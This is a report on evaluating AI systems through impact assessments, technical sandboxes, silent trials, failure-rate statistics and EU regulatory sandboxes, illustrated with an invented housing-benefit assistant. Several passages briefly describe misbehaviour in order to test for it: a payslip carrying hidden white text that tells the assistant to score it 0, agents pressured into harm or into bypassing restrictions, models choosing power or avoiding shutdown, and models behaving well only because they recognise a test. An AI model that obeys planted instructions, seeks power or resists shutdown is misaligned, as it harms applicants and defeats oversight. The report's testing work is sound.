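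The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) tightens the wording slightly, replacing the duty to complete and release an assessment with a duty to complete, approve and publish it. An approver who reads the assessment before signing off should at least catch answers that contradict each other.

It is very hard to find out whether the questionnaire leads departments to change their systems, because each department completes it twice but has to publish only the second version. If the city planned to give tenants no notice in its first version and to send them a letter in its second, readers would see only the plan for a letter and couldn't tell whether the assessment had prompted it. Publishing both versions would take almost no extra work and would let researchers compare them.

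### The record of environmental predictions

Environmental impact assessment is the oldest procedure of this kind, so researchers have had time to check its predictions. Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, compared the size of predicted impacts with what monitoring later showed. Accuracy averaged 44 per cent, a measure of how close each prediction came, not of how many were correct. The average was 53 per cent where the impact was as severe as predicted or milder, but only 33 per cent where it was worse.

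Buckley could test only numerical predictions about things that someone had later measured. That excluded most predictions, and other auditors had the same problem. In the 1980s, Ronald Bisset examined four large British projects and found that 88 per cent of the predictions could not be checked and that fewer than half of the rest were accurate. In 1987, Paul Culhane and colleagues followed up 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements in the United States. Fewer than a third of the outcomes were close to the forecast, but few clearly contradicted it, largely because so many forecasts were vague.

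There is little reason to expect better from assessments of AI. An engineer predicting how salt water will spread from a pipe can rely on physics, whereas the city has to guess how caseworkers and landlords will behave. These audits are more than thirty years old, and environmental modelling has improved since, but a vague prediction is as hard to check now as it was then. A prediction of "little to no impact" on economic interests is too vague to test, while the city's estimate that about one household a year will lose its home could be proved wrong.

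### Is it just paperwork?

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue that institutions construct the "impacts" in an assessment by deciding what to measure, and that the measurement then stands in for the harm people suffer. The measurement may not match that harm. For example, the city can easily measure the average delay, so it may report that the average has fallen from 21 days to 18. That would look like progress even if tenants with several employers now waited longer. Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected, and experts from outside the organisation, to help decide what counts as an impact.

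Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, is more concerned with incentives. Only the company that builds a system knows it well enough to assess it, so regulators have to give the company considerable discretion, which it is likely to use to limit its legal liability and protect its profits. A company might write an assessment that can't be used against it in court, without changing the product.

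The employment-insurance assessment repeats the same paragraph in six answers. This shows that a public department without a profit motive can also treat the duty as paperwork instead of using the questions to think about the system, though a single case can't show how common this is.

Publishing an assessment lets anyone find the repeated paragraph and the contradictory answers. Whether that discourages these practices depends on somebody reading the document and having a way to respond. The EU's rules are weaker here, because a summary written by the deployer is unlikely to reveal contradictions in the answers.

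Outside review would help more, but the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only for systems at Levels II to IV, and the department's own answers determine the level. A department that underestimates the harm can therefore avoid the reviewers who would have pointed this out. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system, but the 2026 regulation requires them to go through the market surveillance authority, and they have to know that there is something to ask for.

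The strongest reply is to give someone the power to refuse approval. Canada does this at Levels III and IV, where a system can't start without approval. Under EU data protection law, an organisation whose assessment shows a high risk it can't reduce must consult the data protection authority before it begins, and the authority can forbid the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no equivalent. It is also missing from the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, so the penalty for ignoring it will depend largely on national law.

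Selbst still thinks assessments are useful because they have a second purpose, which is to record what firms knew, tested and decided so that lawmakers can write better rules later. This can work even if many firms comply reluctantly. The benefit is fairly modest and does little for a tenant who is waiting for her rent money this month.

The city can get more than that from its own assessment if the benefits office doesn't complete it alone. The city could also ask a local advice centre to rate the severity of each harm, publish both sets of ratings, and require an outside reviewer to examine any disagreement of two levels or more. The project team would no longer decide by itself whether anyone checks its answers.

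## Technical sandboxes: how tests are run and what a clean result proves

An impact assessment records what people expect a system to do. Engineers can check some of those expectations by running the system in a technical sandbox, where its mistakes can't affect anyone. The company that sells the housing-benefit assistant did a simple version of this when it tested the assistant on a year of old applications and reported a 60 per cent hit rate. But the city had not yet said which mistakes it would not accept, so the company could have presented almost any figure as a good one.

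### How to build a sandbox test

Testers first write down the conditions of intended use: who will use the system, on which cases, and what they will do with its output. In the city, busy caseworkers will use the assistant on tenants' handwritten forms and phone photos of payslips. If the testers use neatly typed forms instead, they won't learn how well the assistant handles these documents.

Next, the testers cut the system off from anything it could damage. This is easy for the assistant, which needs only copied applications. It is harder for an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or deleting files. If the testers took away the agent's email account, they couldn't find out what it would send. The usual solution is a stub, a dummy service that accepts the agent's request, returns a fixed reply and does nothing else. *OpenSkillRisk*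 (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that use third-party add-ons, has stubs that also record every request. If an agent tries to send a private file to a stranger, the file never leaves the sandbox, but the testers can see the attempt.

The sandbox also needs realistic data, tools and users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, suggests using fake websites, documents and emails in which testers have planted passwords, personal details and malicious instructions. It recommends two sandboxes, one to test whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether somebody can trick the agent into bypassing its restrictions.

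The testers should choose their measures and pass marks before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a measure on which the product did well. Suppose the city sets three. (These numbers and all the others about the city are invented.)

- At least 55 per cent of the applications that the assistant flags contain an error.
- Applicants with several employers are at most twice as likely as other applicants to wait needlessly.
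- The assistant never reports income that doesn't appear in the application.

The assistant passes on the hit rate. In the city's impact assessment, 20 per cent of applicants with several employers wait needlessly, compared with only about 3 per cent of the others. If those figures hold, the assistant fails badly on needless waits. Nobody knows yet how it does on invented income, because the company never checked for any.

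Tests of an agent should measure its actions as well as the result. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, scores the whole sequence of actions, since unsafe steps can lead to a harmless-looking result. An agent that finds a tenant's missing payslip may have opened ten other tenants' files to get it.

The test itself is worth testing too. *OpenSkillRisk* ran a standard agent through its tasks and used the resulting logs and files to check that each task ran to the end, that the risky choice came up, and that there was a safe way to finish the job. Without a safe way, an agent could pass only by refusing to work. After the full run, somebody has to read the failures one by one, because the total doesn't show whether ten failures came from a single bug in reading pound signs or from ten unrelated weaknesses.

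### Recorded cases and simulated workplaces

The cheapest tests use written or recorded cases. *EthicsMH* (Kasu, 2025) offers 125 written dilemmas from mental health care, each with four possible decisions and the reasoning expected of a good answer. ChatGPT drafted them and a mental health professional reviewed every batch. A test like this can show whether a model can identify what a therapist should do when a patient confides a plan to hurt someone, but not how the conversation would go, because there is no patient to change the subject or stop replying. The city's old applications are more realistic, but they can't respond either, so the assistant can't ask for a missing payslip.

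When a system holds conversations, testers often use a second language model to play the user, and they can make this simulated user malicious. In *LPS-Bench*, an agent with an honest user passes if it completes the task with suitable precautions, or stops to ask when the request is ambiguous. With a malicious user, it passes only if it recognises the disguised harmful intent and refuses or stops before doing any harm. The city should test for dishonest applicants even though they never talk to the assistant, because an applicant could add white text to a payslip telling the assistant to give a score of 0.

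Some researchers test office agents in a simulated workplace. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the agent works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with a real command line, file system and web browser. The researchers run local copies of websites for sharing files, storing code and tracking tasks, so nothing the agent posts can reach the public. The agent can also exchange messages with simulated colleagues, one at a time or in groups. These colleagues may try to persuade it to do something harmful, since an agent that behaves well with one polite user may still give in when a colleague insists.

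### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are useful only if they behave enough like people for the system to treat them roughly as it would treat people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same, but had 451 people play the customers instead of the usual language model. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with success rates of up to 77.8 per cent.

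The simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply a name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might say only that she needed help with a return. People also told the agent when they thought it was being ridiculous. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 29 and 15 per cent of people's messages.

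Zhou and colleagues combined these comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models that were better in general were not reliably better at imitating customers, so newer models may not have closed the gap. In a small experiment, instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some of its habits moved closer to human ones while others moved further away.

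The grading was also unreliable. τ-bench checks automatically whether the agent left the database in the correct state. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that about a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. But a tester who sees only the automatic score can't tell which cases are like that.

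Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They ran 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the American participants. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, its success rate with the American participants was 39 per cent. Results also varied with the choice of simulator. In a separate run of all 115 shopping tasks, replacing one simulator with another raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

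The average gap between simulated and real results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), at 20.3 percentage points, than for speakers of Standard American English, at 11.7. The agent succeeded with 39.4 per cent of AAVE speakers and 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers. Among AAVE speakers over 55, success fell to 33.4 per cent, though that group had only 22 members. A benefits office would want to know about these differences before it bought a chatbot for tenants, and a test with simulated tenants could easily fail to reveal them.

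In both studies, paid volunteers acted out instructions about someone else's shopping. A tenant asking about her own rent is likely to be more anxious and less patient, so the gap could be wider in a benefits office. Simulated users are still useful for comparing two versions of a product overnight. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

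### Silent trials on live cases

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people making the decisions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, note that researchers also call this a shadow trial, and describe a major gap in evidence about how medical AI performs in the place where it will be used. Hiding the outputs keeps patients safe and stops the system's warnings from distorting the results. If doctors saw a warning and acted on it, they might prevent the emergency, and the warning would then look like a false alarm.

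The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran such a trial from 7 January to 7 April 2026. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, describe a model that estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will suddenly deteriorate. Every 30 minutes it read 550 items from each patient's electronic record, such as drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers counted four kinds of emergency:

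- a cardiac arrest that required resuscitation
- connection to a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs
- an emergency dose of adrenaline
- an unplanned breathing tube

The researchers counted an emergency as detected if the model raised an alert 1 to 24 hours beforehand. They set the alert threshold in advance, at the level that had caught 80 per cent of emergencies in records from 2021 and 2022.

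Over the 90 days, 62 of the 1,005 patients had 99 emergencies that counted between them. The model detected 73 per cent of these, compared with 39 per cent for the hospital's existing automated tool and 23 per cent for the staff's twice-daily meetings about patients at risk. It raised about one alert for every five days a patient spent in the unit, almost exactly the rate expected from the old records. The fall from 80 to 73 per cent could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 64 to 81.

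The trial also produced information that old records could not. Requests for live data sometimes failed, which the hospital would have to fix before staff could rely on the alerts. Only 4 per cent of alerts were followed by an emergency within 24 hours, so nurses would receive about 24 others for each one that was. A silent trial can't show whether nurses would keep responding.

The model detected 83 per cent of emergencies among white patients and 57 per cent among black patients. Tweedy and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant and caution that some groups had few emergencies. A real gap of 26 points would matter a great deal, and 99 emergencies are too few to rule one out.

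Results on recorded cases don't always carry over to live ones. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a system that reads doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its findings that are real, and has a maximum of 1. On 263 recorded notes, the system scored 0.92 or 0.93 on yes-or-no questions about current side effects, such as whether the patient had one and whether the doctor blamed the immunotherapy. It scored only 0.66 at grading their severity. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, its combined score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.72. The new notes came from later years, used different templates and covered a broader range of cases.

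### What the city could learn from a silent trial

Suppose the city runs the assistant silently for three months. About 5,000 applications arrive, and caseworkers choose 500 to check in the usual way. A hospital records a cardiac arrest whether or not anyone predicted it, as in the Philadelphia trial, but the city discovers an error only if a caseworker checks the application. If the assistant gives a high score to an application that the caseworker lets through, nobody finds out which of them was right.

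The city can fix this by checking a random sample of the applications that caseworkers let through. It should check them after the first payment, so that the trial doesn't make any tenant wait.

### Supervised pilots

A silent trial doesn't show how people respond to the output, so the city also needs a pilot. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends a silent phase, then a pilot to see whether staff understand the output and when they override it, and then a study comparing patients' outcomes with those of a similar group.

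Gallifant and colleagues tested how people worked with their system, using old notes rather than live cases. Seventeen research staff labelled 20 notes, sometimes with the system's suggestions and sometimes without. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the share of notes on which staff graded every current side effect correctly rose from 19.4 to 25.9 per cent. Staff also agreed with each other far more often. The suggestions could have cleared up ambiguous notes, or staff could all have copied the same suggestion, and the study was not designed to separate the two explanations. Copying would be a serious problem in the benefits office, because the caseworker is supposed to be the safeguard.

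A system can also improve people's work without improving outcomes for the people they serve. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial in Kenyan clinics that compared care with and without an AI assistant. Independent clinicians who didn't know which patients had AI-supported care judged the records and treatment plans better in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The city's pilot should therefore count late rent payments as well as errors found.

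### What a clean run proves

Many of the worst failures are rare enough that a test may not produce any. If the city tests the assistant on 3,000 applications and it never invents any income, the test shows that such errors are probably rare, but they could still occur.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

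(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 29,500 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
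| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 1 |

A run of 3,000 test sessions without a failure is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

The 95 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below the bound. Shorter tests are much easier to pass by luck. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) shows that 1/p trials are not enough to reliably distinguish a system that fails at rate p from one that never fails. For example, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 sessions has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure.

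The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected and that the sessions are independent. If the person or program grading the sessions catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If testers make 3,000 applications by changing the names and dates in 30 originals, they learn little more than they would from the 30 alone, for which the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

A single failure in the 3,000 sessions would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per 1,000. If the fault were then repaired, the other 2,999 sessions could not be counted as tests of the repaired system, because the repair changes the system and may break something else.

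### The driving-miles calculation

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far these cars would have to travel to prove they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles without a death. *Certified Control* (2021) cites this figure from their work. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

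That assumes the cars never kill anyone, which is unrealistic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) revisits a harder case from the same RAND work, in which the cars cause some deaths and the company wants to show that they are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. This would take about 5 billion miles of driving, and about 43 people would die along the way even if the cars were that much safer. A more cautious statistical method requires 10 to 20 times that distance.

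No company could drive that far before selling its first car. Even if one did, *Certified Control* says that any change to the code would invalidate the evidence from those miles. This is probably too strict for a small change, since a car with a corrected map is still much the same car. But the engineers would still need to justify counting the old miles, because the calculation doesn't show that they remain valid.

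### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a fail, so it ignores near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the paper estimates the probability that a given question will produce the unwanted behaviour, which it calls the question's elicitation probability. A question that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

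When millions of people use a model, much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous questions. To estimate how dangerous these will be, Jones and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line through them:

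log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here, one question in n scores ψ or higher, and the constants a and b come from the fit. To forecast the worst of 100,000 questions, the researchers extend the line to n = 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the line gives the worst of 100 questions a 10⁻⁶ probability of failure and the worst of 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under this model every further tenfold increase in questions again multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 questions would still have good reason to delay the release.

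The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated up to 100,000 questions for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

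This is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin: when the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate could be 1 in 100. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. One reason for the errors is that the line depends on only ten points, and a different sample of questions would give a different line.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each question and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also worked fairly well for a different behaviour, in which a model taking a multiple-choice test chose answers in which it gained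 power or avoided being shut down.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, but a popular chatbot handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to stay straight at that scale, but checking would cost too much, so nobody knows whether it does.

### The assumption behind the calculations

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a change in the number of questions, not in the questions themselves, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. For cars, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that a company could easily collect miles on empty roads, where there is nobody to hit. The formula would give these miles the same weight as any others. It would also count 3,000 sessions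 in which the simulated customers were polite, or in which the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

If the 3,000 test applications for the housing-benefit assistant are a random sample of the 20,000 that arrive in a year, the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 means the assistant could still invent income for up to 20 applicants a year. Each of them would have to explain money she never earned. One city might accept that risk if caseworkers can easily spot the mistake. If the company sells the assistant to a hundred cities of the same size, the upper bound rises to 2,000 cases a year.

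The bound is much weaker for small groups. One in twenty of the city's applicants has several employers, so the sample contains only about 150 of them. With no failures among 150, the upper bound for this group is about 2 per cent, or 20 of the 1,000 who apply each year. The test can't rule out that all 20 failures would fall on people with several employers, whose payslips are the most complicated to read. To lower this group's bound to 1 in 1,000, the city would need 3,000 of their applications, which is three years' worth. It could borrow some from other cities, or include more of these applications in the test and report their results separately.

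The forecasting method could help here if a language model reads the payslips. The company could run each of the 150 applications a few hundred times to see which ones sometimes lead the assistant to invent income. An application that went wrong twice in 300 runs would show the engineers where to look, even if every ordinary run was clean. The method doesn't help if the software always gives the same answer to the same application, unless the engineers can read the model's probabilities.

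The city also needs to know which version it has tested. If the company replaces the underlying language model every two months, a three-month silent trial will always end with results for a version that is no longer on sale. It is practical to rerun recorded cases after each update, but not to repeat a silent trial. The contract should therefore let the city keep the tested version until it has finished testing the next one.

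## Regulatory sandboxes: how supervised testing works and what it has produced

In the tests described so far, the company or the city decides what to measure and whether the results are good enough. A regulatory sandbox adds an authority that can advise the company, watch the tests and stop them. In return for accepting this supervision, the company may get a clearer idea of what the law requires, temporary relief from certain rules, or protection from fines.

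### The financial sandbox of 2016

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of drugs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016 for firms whose financial products did not fit the existing rules. Each firm tried its product on a small number of customers for a limited time, while the regulator explained which rules applied.

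The regulator reported in 2017 that 146 firms had applied in the first two rounds. It accepted 50 of them, and 41 went on to test. It adapted the safeguards to each product. For example, firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee the customer's money and refund anything lost on the way.

The best evidence that this helped firms comes from a 2024 study by the economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues. Firms entered the sandbox in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had entered with those that had not. Firms that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The researchers attribute this to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

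*AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, gives a much larger figure. It reports that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator had picked these firms from a longer list of applicants, and they had then completed their tests, so they would have attracted some of that extra investment without the sandbox. The 15 per cent estimate is more believable because its study was designed to reduce this problem.

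Neither figure measures safety. Investors care about whether a product will make money, and a loan app with confusing fees might be very profitable. The Institute also reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, which is good for customers only if the regulator still catches the bad products. Ahern notes that policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on competition, one of the sandbox's original aims.

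### Applying to an EU sandbox

Under the EU AI Act, every member state must set up an AI regulatory sandbox or share one with other countries, but firms don't have to use it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that sandboxes aren't limited to high-risk systems, and that a firm can't escape the Act by calling its product a "beta".

Suppose the company behind the housing-benefit assistant has not sold it yet and wants to test it under supervision. Articles 57 and 58 of the Act set out the main stages, and the Commission must add the details in a separate regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is a draft of that regulation, so the steps below that come from it could still change.

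The company can apply together with the city. Under the draft, a system is eligible if it is not yet on the market or in use, or if the company is going to modify it substantially. The authority then considers:

- whether the project faces legal or practical difficulties that a sandbox could help with
- how much regulators and others could learn from it
- how far it serves the public interest
- how mature and economically viable it is
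- how innovative it is

The authority must answer an application within three months, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*. Small firms take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. The draft also lets rejected applicants appeal.

There is a good case that the assistant meets the second and third criteria, since many cities pay housing benefit and would face the same questions. The fourth criterion, economic viability, is harder to justify. In March 2026 comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warned that authorities may find viability complex or even impossible to judge, and noted that the Act doesn't mention this test. It also seems a poor way to choose what to supervise, because a product's profitability doesn't show whether it raises new questions or could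 harm people.

### The sandbox plan

Once a company is accepted, it agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority. Under the draft, the plan must include a timetable with an end date, the aims and scope of the work, the legal requirements to examine, and any use of personal data. If the risks make them necessary, it must also include safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the company wants to test on real cases, the sandbox plan includes the plan for those tests.

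The authority might choose to examine the assistant's accuracy and how humans oversee it. The company could then run the technical tests and the silent trial under supervision. The draft doesn't expressly require pass marks or a consultation with the people affected, so the city should ask for both. Otherwise, the company could complete the plan without anyone having set a limit on needless delays.

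The assistant processes tenants' payslips, so the data protection authority must take part in the supervision. Article 59 of the Act allows companies to reuse personal data in a sandbox to develop certain systems in the public interest. A system that improves public services might qualify. Companies must keep the data secure, not share it with outsiders, and delete it afterwards. Article 59 does not cover other systems, and the EDPS asked the Commission to state clearly that these still need a valid legal basis under data protection law.

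### Testing on real applicants

Real-world testing is a temporary trial of an unreleased system with real people or in its real setting. Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for high-risk systems such as the assistant. The company needs a testing plan approved by the market surveillance authority, an entry in an EU database, and qualified people to oversee the trial. The trial can last six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Caseworkers must be able to reverse or disregard anything the assistant recommends.

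Participants must give informed consent beforehand. They must be told what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for the AI system's recommendations to be reversed or disregarded. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and have their data deleted. Consent is not required in law enforcement when asking for it would make the test impossible.

These conditions are sensible but difficult to meet in a benefits office. A tenant who needs her rent money may doubt that she can safely refuse a request from the office that decides her claim. To make refusal safe, the city could have an advice centre ask for consent and hide the answer from caseworkers until they have made the first payment.

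A caseworker can reverse a recommendation by cancelling the check with one click, but that doesn't undo two weeks of waiting, let alone an eviction. The city could meet the purpose of this condition by paying every participant on time and carrying out the checks afterwards.

Consent also makes the trial smaller. In an invented example, 600 applicants agree and one in twenty has several employers, as in the city as a whole. The trial then includes only 30 people from the group the city is most worried about. If the assistant needlessly flags 20 per cent of them, the trial should produce about six such cases. A redesigned version that halved the rate should produce about three, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

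Inside a sandbox, Article 76 of the 2024 Act allows the authority to waive both the time limit and the separate condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A longer trial could solve the problem of small numbers, but it is much harder to see why supervision should replace protection for vulnerable people. The authority must still agree with the company on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights.

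A company can also test in real conditions outside a sandbox. The authority must still approve its plan, but under the 2024 text, a plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. If the authority is overworked, a trial could therefore go ahead without anyone there having read the plan. The 2026 amendment extended real-world testing and added Article 60a, which the Commission had proposed for products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft.

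### Stopping a test, fines and damages

Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that testing reveals must be reduced. If no effective measure exists, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and must inform the Commission's AI Office. The draft also allows suspension if the company breaks the terms of the plan. The plan could name some stopping conditions in advance, such as a participant with a correct application receiving an eviction notice during a check.

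The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others during the test. If the assistant delays a payment and a tenant loses her home, she can sue for compensation under the ordinary rules. She would still have to find a lawyer and show that the delay led to the eviction.

The authority won't, however, fine the company for breaking the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* extends this protection to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for those laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

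This protection makes sense because a company that expects a fine for every fault will show the regulator as few faults as possible, and the regulator will learn very little. The drawback is that when the official guidance is wrong, no fine follows and the injured tenant has to rely on a lawsuit. The quality of the guidance therefore matters more than it would in ordinary enforcement.

### What the exit report is worth

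At the end, the company can ask for written proof of what it did in the sandbox. The authority also writes an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons learned. Under the draft, the authority has two months to write this report, which must explain how the main legal questions were resolved and record any serious incidents.

The company can use both documents to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. Regulators and the independent bodies that check some products must take them "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent. But the draft states that leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, so nobody has to assume the system complies with the law.

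This limit protects buyers because the draft requires the written proof to state whether the project was completed, and a project can be completed with bad results. A city official who hears that the assistant "has been through the sandbox" should ask for the exit report before drawing any conclusion.

Ahern expects the same limit to put some companies off. A company that follows harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose, does get a presumption of conformity, but this option is mostly theoretical for now. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide by the European Parliament's research service, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others are ready, advice from the regulator may be the clearest answer a small company can get.

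### Where Europe stands

The 2026 amendment moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, only four months before most of the rules for high-risk systems such as the assistant take effect. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, a company that applies the same day might not hear back until early November. It would then have a month to agree on a plan, run its tests and correct any faults.

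Few countries were ready for the old deadline. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* cites a 2025 count by Ahern in which only Spain had a sandbox running under the Act. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had announced no plans. Denmark also had a working sandbox, but it focused on data protection law.

The AI Office may now open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it is not required to. Small and medium-sized firms will have priority. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on the original proposal, gave 2028 as the starting date.

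The Commission has also been slow to adopt its detailed rules. Marcelin noted in spring 2026 that they had still not been adopted, so countries had to design their sandboxes and train staff without knowing the final requirements. The amendment then added to the Commission's work by requiring the rules to cover governance and the role of data protection authorities as well.

On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, according to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation says countries should set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable and what information stays confidential. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text encourages cross-border sandboxes and calls for joint guidance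 on how to evaluate them.

The non-binding recommendation allows temporary exemptions from legal requirements, whereas Ahern counts the inability to relax rules among the drawbacks of AI Act sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks the Commission's proposal was more ambitious than it looked, and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government briefing in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

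### What AI sandboxes have found

Spain was the first EU country to pilot an AI sandbox and gave it a legal basis by royal decree in 2023. Twelve high-risk systems began testing in 2025. That December, the Spanish AI supervisory agency drew on the experience to publish guidelines on how to comply with the Act. The guidelines came out well before the rules applied and are useful to companies that never entered the sandbox. But a buyer can't learn from them whether any of the twelve systems became safer.

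Norway's data protection authority has provided more detail because it publishes a report on each project. It opened its sandbox before the AI Act existed and chose four of 25 applicants in the first round in 2021. The sandbox offers advice on data protection law but no exemptions from it.

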